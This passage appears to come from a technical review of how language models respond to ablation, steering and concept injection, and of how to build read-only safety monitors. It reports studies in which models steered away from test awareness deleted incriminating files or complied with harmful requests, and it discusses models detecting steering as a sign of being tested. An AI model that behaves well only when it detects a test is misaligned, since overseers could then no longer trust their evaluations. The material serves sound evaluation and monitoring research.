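Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

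Part of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final activation by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often makes the activation shorter, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. If the divisor shrinks by about 2%, a logit of 15 gains 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling can make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

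Another part comes from components that normally cancel some of the ablated component's effect. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair much more generally. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the activation from the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each of various later components supported the right verdict and fitted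 a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ.

A component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the normal run, so it opposes the verdict. It contributes +1 when the signal is set to 0 and +4 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who compared only the normal and ablated runs would think that a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule in every run. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well.

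This is good evidence for a standing counterweight in these cases, but Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text, so how much each cause contributes probably depends on the task and the method of measurement.

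The λ scale also shows why different ablations give different results. Setting an activation to zero doesn't necessarily remove the signal, because zero may lie anywhere relative to the values for true and false statements. If a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, the midpoint is 4, and setting the activation from 6 to 0 gives λ = −2. This pushes the neuron well past 2, its value for the false statement. Swapping in the activation from a matched prompt always gives λ = −1, so the results are easier to compare.

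Self-repair also complicates the detector for hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen force later neurons into range, neurons after those may compensate, so the measured loss doesn't exactly match how much of the answer depended on unnatural activity.

The safest way to find backups is to remove more than one component. In the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the right name when the main ones are missing. Ablating only a backup has little effect, as in the earlier example where either component was enough. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the output of all 144 heads harmed the model's answer less than replacing only the 26 in the known circuit for this task, so the effects of separate ablations are not additive. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method that removes the main circuit first and then measures which remaining components have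 become important. An auditor who deletes a suspected signal and sees no change in the answer should check for backups in the same way before concluding that the model doesn't use the signal.

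## How models respond when their activations are altered

Researchers who patch or steer a model to test it usually assume that the model can't detect the change. If it can, its answer may be partly a response to being altered, and the test no longer shows how the model behaves unaltered.

Steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is a fixed vector that represents a concept and the number α sets the strength. To get a vector for "bread", a researcher can save the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activation for the same prompt with other words. The experiments below all steered models on test prompts, so they did not affect any user's answer.

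The added vector stays in the residual stream, so later layers may be able to detect it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, calculate how hard this is if natural activations follow a normal distribution. When the activations vary equally in every direction, with standard deviation σ, the best detector measures how far h′ has moved along v, and its success depends on the ratio α|v|/σ. If the detector flags shifts above 2σ, it wrongly flags 2.3% of unaltered activations. It catches only 6.7% of injections when the ratio is 0.5, but 97.7% when the ratio is 4. A transformer could easily compute this detector, which is just a weighted sum with a threshold, but the calculation doesn't show whether real models compute anything like it.

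### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words and added them to the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model writes the word first and infers the injection from its own text.

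Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no" to, and it didn't answer "yes" more often. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

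The model did not report most injections, even when they clearly changed its reply. In one reply after an injection of the vector for "ocean", it denied any injection and added that "the ocean remains calm". Detection also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept. Typical safety tests don't mention injections, so the 20% success rate probably overstates how often an untrained model would report steering during such a test.

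Steering can also change a model's account of what it has already done. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the activations before the inserted reply, the model said the word was intentional and explained it. An auditor who steers a model into an action and then asks why it acted that way should therefore not treat the explanation as independent evidence.

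### Introspection or a general alarm

Later experiments suggest that models often detect an injected concept without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%, but they named the right concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9%, respectively. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Neither model reported an injection in the 80 trials without one.

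Part of the effect is a tendency to say yes to strange questions that resemble the original. At one setting, the steered Qwen model said 29% of the time that it detected a feeling of having hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the original question more often, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect. But at many other layers, the model was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

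*Can LLMs Introspect?* adds a comparison to Lindsey's design. Some prompts told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without any change to its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called these cases injections too. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models' reports could therefore be a general response to anything unusual, although the paper doesn't claim to show that models lack introspection.

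*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced Gemma-3-27B's reports of injected concepts to features in the layers just after the injection. These features respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". A single direction that promotes "yes" can't account for these reports. If adding a vector moves an activation towards "yes" along that direction, subtracting it moves the activation away, so only one of the two should produce a report. But for 23.3% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, steering in either direction produced a report.

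The base version of Gemma, which has had only its initial training on text, reported an injection about as often without one as with one. The open model OLMo could distinguish the two cases only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Ordinary training may also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction linked to refusals from Gemma's activations, detection at one strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar sign of hidden detection in trials where the model denied an injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but the last layers lowered them again, so a denial doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the change.

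Steering can affect a model's answers even if it is switched off before the question is asked. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that injects a concept vector during the first turn of a conversation and removes it before the second. The text is the same with and without the injection, yet under some prompts the later answers still carried information about which concept had been injected. The paper proposes that a trace of the concept persists and later processing uses it, much as a live adapter's effects stay in the KV cache after the adapter is switched off.

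Philosophers have good reason to care whether any of this is introspection, but it matters less to someone designing a safety test. Even a crude mechanism that responds to any disturbance would be enough to make a steered model behave differently from an unsteered one.

### Models trained to detect steering

Without specific training, models are unreliable at detecting vectors injected into their activations, but a little training makes some of them very good at it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained LoRA adapters for seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The training examples included vectors for 500 concepts, random vectors, prompts that suggested the wrong concept, and prompts with no injection. They tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best one, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named the concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven reported an injection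 on any of the 125 prompts without one.

Detecting the alteration did not help the models resist it. For five of the seven models, the researchers made vectors that push the model towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question, and measured how often it gave that answer.

| Model | Injections detected, before training | Injections detected, after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before training | Steered to the wrong answer, after training |
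|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five trained models became easier to steer, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of the increase arises because the test counts incoherent answers as failures to steer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and so gave more of the intended wrong answers. The smaller Qwen model learned to detect most injections but became only slightly easier to steer, so better detection did not consistently bring greater susceptibility.

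The trained Qwen 2.5 32B also complied with harmful requests more often. Without steering, its compliance rose from 1% to 23%. With a vector that promotes compliance, it complied 32 to 36 points more often than the original. The unsteered increase accounts for 22 points of that gap, so most of the damage came from the training and not from a special weakness to steering. General ability also fell, with Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropping from 82.8% to 13.0%. Running the adapter at 90% strength kept detection at its full level but brought the maths score back only to 33.2%.

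The researchers found that vectors added to Gemma for different concepts point in different directions at first, and later layers gradually turn them towards a shared one. Their average cosine similarity with that direction rises from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer, where the model can use it to answer "yes". The training did not reward the model for cancelling the vector's effect on its other answers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that resistance would need its own training objective. It is unknown whether a model can learn both detection and resistance.

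The trained detectors also miss nearly all vectors of some kinds. Gemma detected 89% of vectors made from differences between averages, the kind it was trained on, and 91% of those from logistic regression, which point in similar directions. It detected only 1% of vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. This selective detection differs from the general alarm in models without detection training, so results for trained detectors are weak evidence of what an ordinary model will detect.

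### Steering against test awareness

Despite these problems, developers have a good reason to steer models in tests. Steering can suppress a model's internal representation of being tested without changing the prompt, which helps show whether the model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an experiment of this kind on 100 artificial scenarios in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. The unsteered model mentioned that it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. The researchers then suppressed directions linked to tests. They got some of these directions from a sparse autoencoder and others by taking the difference between the activations for contrasting descriptions, such as one of an assistant in a simulated conversation and one of an assistant talking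 to a user.

Every vector made the model mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors and was between 0% and 5% with most of the others. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features from the sparse autoencoder, scaled to the same length as the test-related ones. These reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

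The random features are an imperfect control. They don't match the contrast vectors, which varied in length, and they may have little to do with how the model acts in these scenarios. A stricter control would use features that change the model's behaviour about as much as the contrast vectors do but are unrelated to tests. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some vectors mix test awareness with ethical behaviour, although the descriptions used to make the contrast vectors didn't mention good or bad conduct.

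The researchers also ran the same scenarios on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, reading its activations without steering them. Even among replies that didn't mention a test, the test-related features weakly predicted which would be misaligned. This correlation suggests that the features have some influence in ordinary runs, but it can't establish that.

The effect of steering also varied between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, misaligned actions rose from none to one or a few. On a test about financial crimes, they stayed at zero. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, steering mostly made the model more willing to comply with harmful instructions, and the model did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own. In the 100 scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 under the most effective steering misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the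 time without steering.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding that suppressing test awareness led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same pattern, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The obvious interpretation is that the models would be somewhat easier to misuse in real life than in tests. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. Suppressing test awareness would then remove a defence that the model has in real conversations, making it look less safe than it is.

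In other models, awareness of a test can make behaviour worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, trained probes on passages where three open models reasoned about whether they were being tested. They found the 800 rows of the models' weight matrices most closely aligned with a probe's direction m and changed each row w to w + αm. This edit to the weights adds α(m · x) to a neuron's input, where x is the vector the neuron receives. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, between 7% and 23% of the models' unsteered reasoning showed awareness of a test. Steering away from awareness reduced this share to zero in all three models, and steering towards it raised the share to between 19% and 64%.

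The effect on harmful behaviour was much less consistent. On HarmBench, the models' compliance didn't change significantly. On tool-use tasks with obviously fictional details, steering towards test awareness made the models more likely to carry out harmful requests, perhaps because nobody would be harmed. On tasks with realistic details, Qwen3-32B carried out twice as many harmful requests when steered away from test awareness. Developers therefore can't assume that test awareness always makes a model look safer.

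Changing the prompt may work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model whose replies contain a marker that responds to signs of a test. Adding a statement to the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while steering with vectors was less effective. This is a reason to try a prompt first, since prompting doesn't edit the activations directly. But real users seldom tell a chatbot that they aren't testing it, so another model might treat the statement itself as a sign of a test. A more realistic scenario would avoid both that risk and direct edits to the activations.

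### Replacing one observer effect with another

Steering a model to suppress its test awareness removes one observer effect but may introduce another. The developer wants to know how the model behaves when there are no signs of a test and no steering, but the steered test measures its behaviour with both present. The two behaviours match only if the steering vector cancels the influence of those signs and has no other effect.

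A developer can check this on prompts with no signs of a test. The numbers in this invented example are rates of misaligned actions.

| Prompts | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious test | 0% | 6% |
| Realistic, no signs of a test | 2% | 8% |

The steered test gives 6%, but the true rate in real use is 2%. Steering adds 6 points even on realistic prompts, where there is little test awareness to remove, so the increase probably comes from the vector's other effects. If the bottom row were 6% and 6%, the steered test would have given the right answer. A developer with plenty of realistic prompts wouldn't need steering, but a small set could be enough to check a vector before using it on scenarios that are hard to make realistic.

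If developers steer a model only in tests, a model that detects the steering can infer that it is being tested. For example, a model that detected 20% of injections and never raised a false alarm would have conclusive evidence of a test in a fifth of the steered runs, even though the steering was meant to hide the test. These experiments provide no evidence that current models use such a signal to behave better, and Lindsey's results suggest that they rarely report it unless asked. But the trained models in *Steering Awareness* were best at detecting difference vectors, which developers often use to counter test awareness.

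A steered model may still be aware that it is being tested after it stops saying so. According to Zvi, steering Opus 4.6 reduced spoken awareness but had much less effect on unspoken awareness. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoder showed fewer signs of test awareness when they steered the same model away from its representation of being tested. The size of the change may depend on how it is measured, so it helps to check the activations in steered runs as well as the text.

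### Side effects

A steering vector usually changes more than its target because directions for different concepts are rarely at right angles. Suppose the vector has a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the direction for refusing a request. Adding it also moves the activation 2 units towards refusal, and subtracting it moves the activation 2 units away. Stronger steering increases both the intended and unintended changes. Like patching, it can also push activations outside the range that later layers normally handle.

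High strengths often damage the model's output overall. Lindsey saw replies that were garbled or dominated by the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of their detection rates, but they required only 5% of replies to be coherent to keep a setting. Near that cutoff, a detection rate of 30% would mean that the model detected the change in only 1.5% of all trials. Anthropic had to steer Sonnet 4.5 more weakly in long conversations than in single replies to keep it from deteriorating.

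Milder damage is harder to recognise and can distort a safety test in either direction. A model can look safe because it is too confused to operate the tool it would need to delete evidence, or dangerous because it can still operate the tool but no longer considers the consequences. In one of Anthropic's steered runs, Sonnet 4.5 did its routine work and then deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion, which was unusual for misaligned replies in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been carrying out every available action without considering the ethics, or that the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

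An unintended change can also look like an improvement, as when live adapters made a model hedge. Researchers should therefore test a steered model on ordinary tasks at the same strength they use in the safety test, and count incoherent replies separately instead of treating them as safe. They should also report results at several strengths. If misaligned actions appear only at strengths where the model also begins to fail at simple arithmetic, those actions are probably more a result of damage from the vector than evidence about the model.

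## Tampering risk and the guarantees of read-only access

A developer who steers a model has to test it again with the steering on, because the old results may no longer hold. A read-only monitor makes this unnecessary. If every token has the same probability with the monitor as without it, the developer can keep relying on earlier tests of the model.

### Test results that carry over

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A read-only monitor doesn't change these, so the total probability of any group of answers, such as the harmful ones, also stays the same. Suppose testers collect 3,000 answers without the monitor and find none that are harmful. They can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers on such prompts is below 0.1%, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. The same limit applies after they attach the monitor.

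With a live adapter, the developer has to raise the limit by the largest change the adapter could make. If it can shift the probability of any group of answers by up to 5 percentage points, the limit rises from 0.1% to 5.1%. This weakens the guarantee most for rare behaviours, which safety tests often measure. A low average KL divergence doesn't rule out a large relative increase in these behaviours. Raising the rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 1% requires a divergence of only 0.014 nats per answer, or about 0.00003 per token in answers of 500 tokens. Obeso and colleagues measured 0.0046 per token with a strong penalty, which is far more than such an increase requires.

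Read-only monitors also don't interact with each other through the model. A developer can retrain a probe every week or run five at once, and the tests of the model still apply. By contrast, five live adapters that can each be on or off give 32 versions of the model, and testing one version doesn't show how the other 31 behave. With either kind of access, the developer still has to test each monitor's threshold and the refusals it triggers.

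The strongest assurance that earlier tests of the model still apply comes from building the monitor so that it cannot affect the answer. A probe, a side network or a detector on a second copy passes nothing back to the live run, and a masked adapter has no effect until the answer is complete. This assurance covers every prompt, provided that the software matches the design. Measuring how closely the monitored model matches the original gives weaker assurance, because the result covers only prompts like the ones tested and no longer holds once the developer retrains the adapter or updates the model. A live adapter that nobody has compared with the original provides no assurance, even if its AUC is high.

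### Hooks that read or replace

Much of the software used to build monitors allows both reading and writing. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, lets a developer attach a function called a hook to any part of a model. According to the PyTorch documentation page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the hook runs each time that part of the model has computed an output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output; otherwise, the model continues with the original output. Adding one line of code can therefore make a monitor that only reads a model's outputs change them.

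Older PyTorch documentation stated that a hook "should not modify the input or output". In the PyTorch forum thread *Why not modify forward hook output?*, a user quoted this rule and pointed out that a hook could change the output in place, so the rule was only a convention. In another thread, *Using forward hooks to modify the output of the neural network*, a user advised anyone who wanted to change outputs to update to PyTorch 1.2.0 or later.

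A monitor can also write by accident. Suppose a probe scales each activation to length 1 before scoring it, so the activation (2.0, 1.8) from the two-token example becomes (0.74, 0.67). If the code overwrites the original vector to save memory, instead of storing the result in a new one, the model continues with the scaled activation and the probability of "approve" falls from 55% to 52%. The hook returns nothing and the probe's score is the same either way, so the developer could easily miss the mistake.

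Serving software can also offer both kinds of access. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for vLLM with "passive programming", which saves internal states and leaves the model's text intact, and "active programming", which alters them. The components for both attach to vLLM through the same mechanism. A configuration file sets the steering vector, its strength and the layers, but a request can override these settings. Because a request could override a strength of zero in the file, an operator who wants read-only access should leave out the steering component.

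### Copies and separate processes

The simplest way to enforce read-only access is to give the monitor a copy of the activations. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that does this for models in use. It copies selected activations from the GPU to the host computer's memory, where the probes run. A probe that overwrites its copy doesn't change the model's own activations. Probes can send back only three signals: continue, flag or abort. Abort is the only intervention in the current version, but Khatri plans to add steering.

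The copy must also contain the right activations. In some models on vLLM, a layer passes on the residual stream in two parts, which the next layer adds. A hook that copies only the first part gets the MLP's output, so the probe runs without an error on numbers it was not trained on. Undercurrent adds the two parts in new memory. Its tests compare the result with activations from a different program and allow a relative error of 0.1%.

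Undercurrent can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe pauses the model while it runs, so it can stop a request before the next token, although on vLLM at least one extra token usually gets through. The operator can set a time limit, such as 250 milliseconds, and choose whether the answer continues unchecked (failing open) or ends (failing closed) if the probe exceeds the limit or crashes. Khatri considers failing closed appropriate for safety checks and failing open for quality monitoring.

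After five failures in a row, the library logs a warning and switches the probe to a mode in which the system waits until the probe finishes. From Khatri's description, the operator's choice of failing open or closed seems to no longer apply in this mode, so an operator who relies on a safety probe to fail closed should treat the warning as urgent. On vLLM, waiting for a probe that has a time limit also delays every other request in the same batch.

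An asynchronous probe receives copies of the model's activations through a queue while the model keeps writing. By default, the probe can't delay the answer, but it may miss some of the activations. Khatri tested a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took per token. The queue held four activations, and the probe processed about half of the 1,008 activations. With a setting that makes the model wait whenever the queue is full, the probe processed all of them, but the model ran at less than half its normal speed.

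Copying protects the live run from careless code but not from malicious code, which can usually reach the model's memory if it runs in the same process. This matters because Undercurrent accepts probes from third-party packages. A separate process is safer, since the operating system keeps the two programs' memory apart and the monitor receives only what the serving program sends. Undercurrent already passes activations between processes when vLLM runs its engine in its own process, with up to one step of delay. Khatri built this for technical reasons and does not present it as a defence.

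Even when the probes run in a separate process, the hook that copies the activations has to run inside the serving program, and the developer has to trust it. But the hook is small and rarely needs to change, so the developer can review it carefully once and then replace the probes as often as necessary.

### Comparing runs with the monitor on and off

A developer could also run the same prompts with the monitor on and off and compare the answers. If the model always picks the most likely token, a read-only monitor should leave the text identical. But two runs often differ even without a monitor.

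Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of this variation to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Servers process several users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions. In one experiment, a Qwen model received the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked the most likely token. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

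A read-only monitor can change a model's answer without directly changing any activation. If the monitor delays a request, the request may end up in a different batch, with different rounding. On a server where rounding depends on the batch, a developer can expect at most that adding the monitor will affect answers no more than ordinary changes in traffic do.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026), Khatri measured how rounding affects the text and the probes in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, changing the batch size moved the activations by about 1% of their length. This changed the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts, and the text had diverged by the 20th token for 25%. In a 32-bit format, changing the batch size never changed the text.

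Khatri then trained 768 probes to detect positive film reviews or spam, and applied them to pairs of runs that differed in batch size or number format. The table shows how many verdicts changed between the runs in each pair.

| Token the probe reads | All texts | Texts with the same tokens | Texts with different tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
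| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

Rounding changes the probes' verdicts mainly by changing the text the model writes, and it has almost no direct effect on the probes themselves. Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy, because some verdicts become right while others become wrong. The tasks were fairly easy, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive.

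An on/off comparison therefore needs a baseline comparison between two sets of runs without the monitor. Suppose 25% of answers differ between the unmonitored runs. With 1,000 separate prompts in each comparison, about 29% of answers would have to differ between the monitored and unmonitored runs for the gap to be statistically significant. To detect a monitor that raised the share of differing answers by one percentage point, the developer would need about 14,000 prompts in each comparison.

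Removing the rounding differences makes the test much more sensitive. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. In a separate speed test, this increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar option, still in beta, which includes a fixed order of addition for LoRA adapters. Splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can also change the rounding, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents a way to prevent this. If everything else is fixed, a single difference between the runs then shows that the monitor has interfered, though an exact match covers only the prompts tested.

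*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical test for servers that can't reproduce runs exactly. A trusted copy of the model processes the finished answer and uses the same random seed to work out which token it would have picked at each position. Since it works from the text the server produced, one early difference doesn't affect all the later comparisons. Normally, over 98% of tokens match. Within 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly detected a model compressed to 4 bits. For one model, it had trouble detecting the smallest faults, such as a slightly higher sampling temperature, when the normal runs came from different types of GPU.

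Karvonen and colleagues tested for serving errors, but their method should also detect a monitor that writes often. It would probably miss one that writes to a single answer in a million, because nearly all the tokens it checked would be correct. Such tests help find bugs, but they can't replace a design that keeps the monitor away from the live run.

### Damage from a faulty or altered monitor

A monitor can fail because of a bug or because someone has altered it. If it only reads and logs, it can raise false alarms or miss harmful answers. In the worst case, a monitor that misses them leaves users with the unmonitored model, whose behaviour the developer has already tested. Those tests offer little reassurance if the developer considered the model safe to release only with a working monitor. A read-only monitor can also leak private information, since the activations it reads depend on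 what the user wrote.

If the monitor can halt the model, it can also block good answers. Automatic retries give it more influence. Suppose the system generates a new answer after every halt, and a faulty probe rejects every answer except an unusual one that the model gives 1 time in 1,000. With unlimited retries, every user would eventually get that answer. With at most three retries, the model has four chances to produce it, so a user's chance of getting it is at most 4 in 1,000. A developer should therefore limit retries even for a read-only monitor.

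A monitor with write access can do everything a read-only monitor can, and it can also change what the model says. Ordinary logs would record the altered text as the model's own answer. The monitor's writes can also change the activations that other monitors read, so a faulty live adapter may disable the probes that could have detected the fault. Tests of the original model don't establish how much damage such a monitor could do.

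Developers also get adapters from other people, which creates a supply-chain risk. An adapter changes the model's weights, so anyone who can alter the file before it reaches the server can alter the model. Testing how well the adapter detects hallucinations might not reveal the change, because an altered adapter could still detect them while adding a behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, as in some model organisms. Configuration files carry a similar risk if they specify a steering vector, and Ko and colleagues hope that developers will share these files.

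A linear probe is much safer to accept from someone else as data than as program code, which needs as much scrutiny as any other software that runs on the server. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, the probe is 4,097 numbers (one weight per coordinate and a bias), which the developer's own code uses to compute a score. If someone has altered the numbers, the score will be wrong, but the numbers can't write to the model. In one of Khatri's examples, Undercurrent stores a trained probe as a file of numbers and a description of the layer and token it reads.

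### Limits on the size of a write

Developers might hope to make write access safe by limiting the size of each write, but a small write can have a large effect. Suppose the rest of a model turns a two-dimensional activation into a gap between the logits of "approve" and "reject" equal to

0.3h₁ − 40h₂.

For h = (10, 0), the gap is 3. A cap limits each write to 1% of the length of h, which is 0.1.

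| Write | Length of the write | Gap between the logits | Probability of "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.00 | 95.3% |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 3.03 | 95.4% |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | −1.00 | 26.9% |

Both writes are within the cap, but only the second changes the predicted token. A developer can use the cap to limit the change in behaviour only if they also know how strongly the rest of the model can amplify a write. Here the gap can change by at most about 40 times the length of the write, so a cap of 0.01 would keep the gap above 2.5.

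For a real model, the corresponding number is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers with provable bounds. A model with a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The network appeared to operate far from this worst case, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case, so a bound that large is not useful as a guarantee.

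Measurements on larger models also show that direction matters. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) rotated activations towards different directions while keeping their length fixed. Very small changes had little effect, which favours strict caps. However, the effect on the output probabilities varied between directions by a factor of up to about 70. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that scrambling the direction of part of the residual stream was far more disruptive than weakening that part.

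*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested writes to Qwen3-32B's activations on multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly after rewording. Adding a vector that pointed from the reworded question's activation towards the original's restored the right answer in 16 of 37 cases. Random vectors of the same length never did in 148 attempts. A cap on the length of writes would therefore not distinguish the targeted vectors from the random ones.

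A 1% cap looks even less reassuring given the effects of rounding. In Khatri's experiments, rounding differences of about 1% changed the text within 20 tokens for a quarter of prompts. Those differences weren't aimed at any particular answer, so a write that targets one could do more.

The system could instead cap the change in the output probabilities. It would then need the original model's predictions at every token, which usually means running the original model as well. With that much computation, the monitor could run on a second copy instead. If the monitor writes only in the last layer or two, however, the system would need to repeat only a small part of the computation.

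### Gates, logs and signatures

A gate lets a monitor write only under certain conditions. *GAPS* (2026) describes two gates from earlier work. CAST writes only if the activation aligns closely enough with a chosen direction, while DSAS multiplies the write by the output of a probe.

A gate that closes completely guarantees a limit on how often writes can change the model's answers. With the same random choices, the gated model and the original produce the same text until the gate first opens. If the gate would open on a share q of the original model's answers, the frequency of any type of answer can change by at most q. A developer can measure q with a read-only monitor before allowing any writes. If q is 0.1%, the 0.1% limit on harmful answers from the earlier example rises only to 0.2%. The guarantee holds only for prompts like those used to measure q, because users who deliberately trigger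 the gate will open it more often. It also doesn't apply to a gate that only reduces the write. If a probe's output falls to 0.007, the write is very small but not zero.

Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), combines a gate with a limit on where the activation can end up. The vector v points towards the model's usual assistant persona, and the method replaces h with

h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0).

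If v has length 1, τ = 5 and v · h = 3, the method adds 2v to h. If v · h is 5 or more, it adds nothing. Using this method at 8 layers of Qwen3-32B and 16 layers of Llama-3.3-70B reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

That is a good reason to consider such a write, but it also shows how much a limited write can change behaviour. The researchers set τ so that a quarter of the projections in their calibration data fell below it. The gate would therefore open often, and q would be too large to give a useful limit. The method's safety depends on the choice of v and τ, and the developer has to test the capped model to check that choice.

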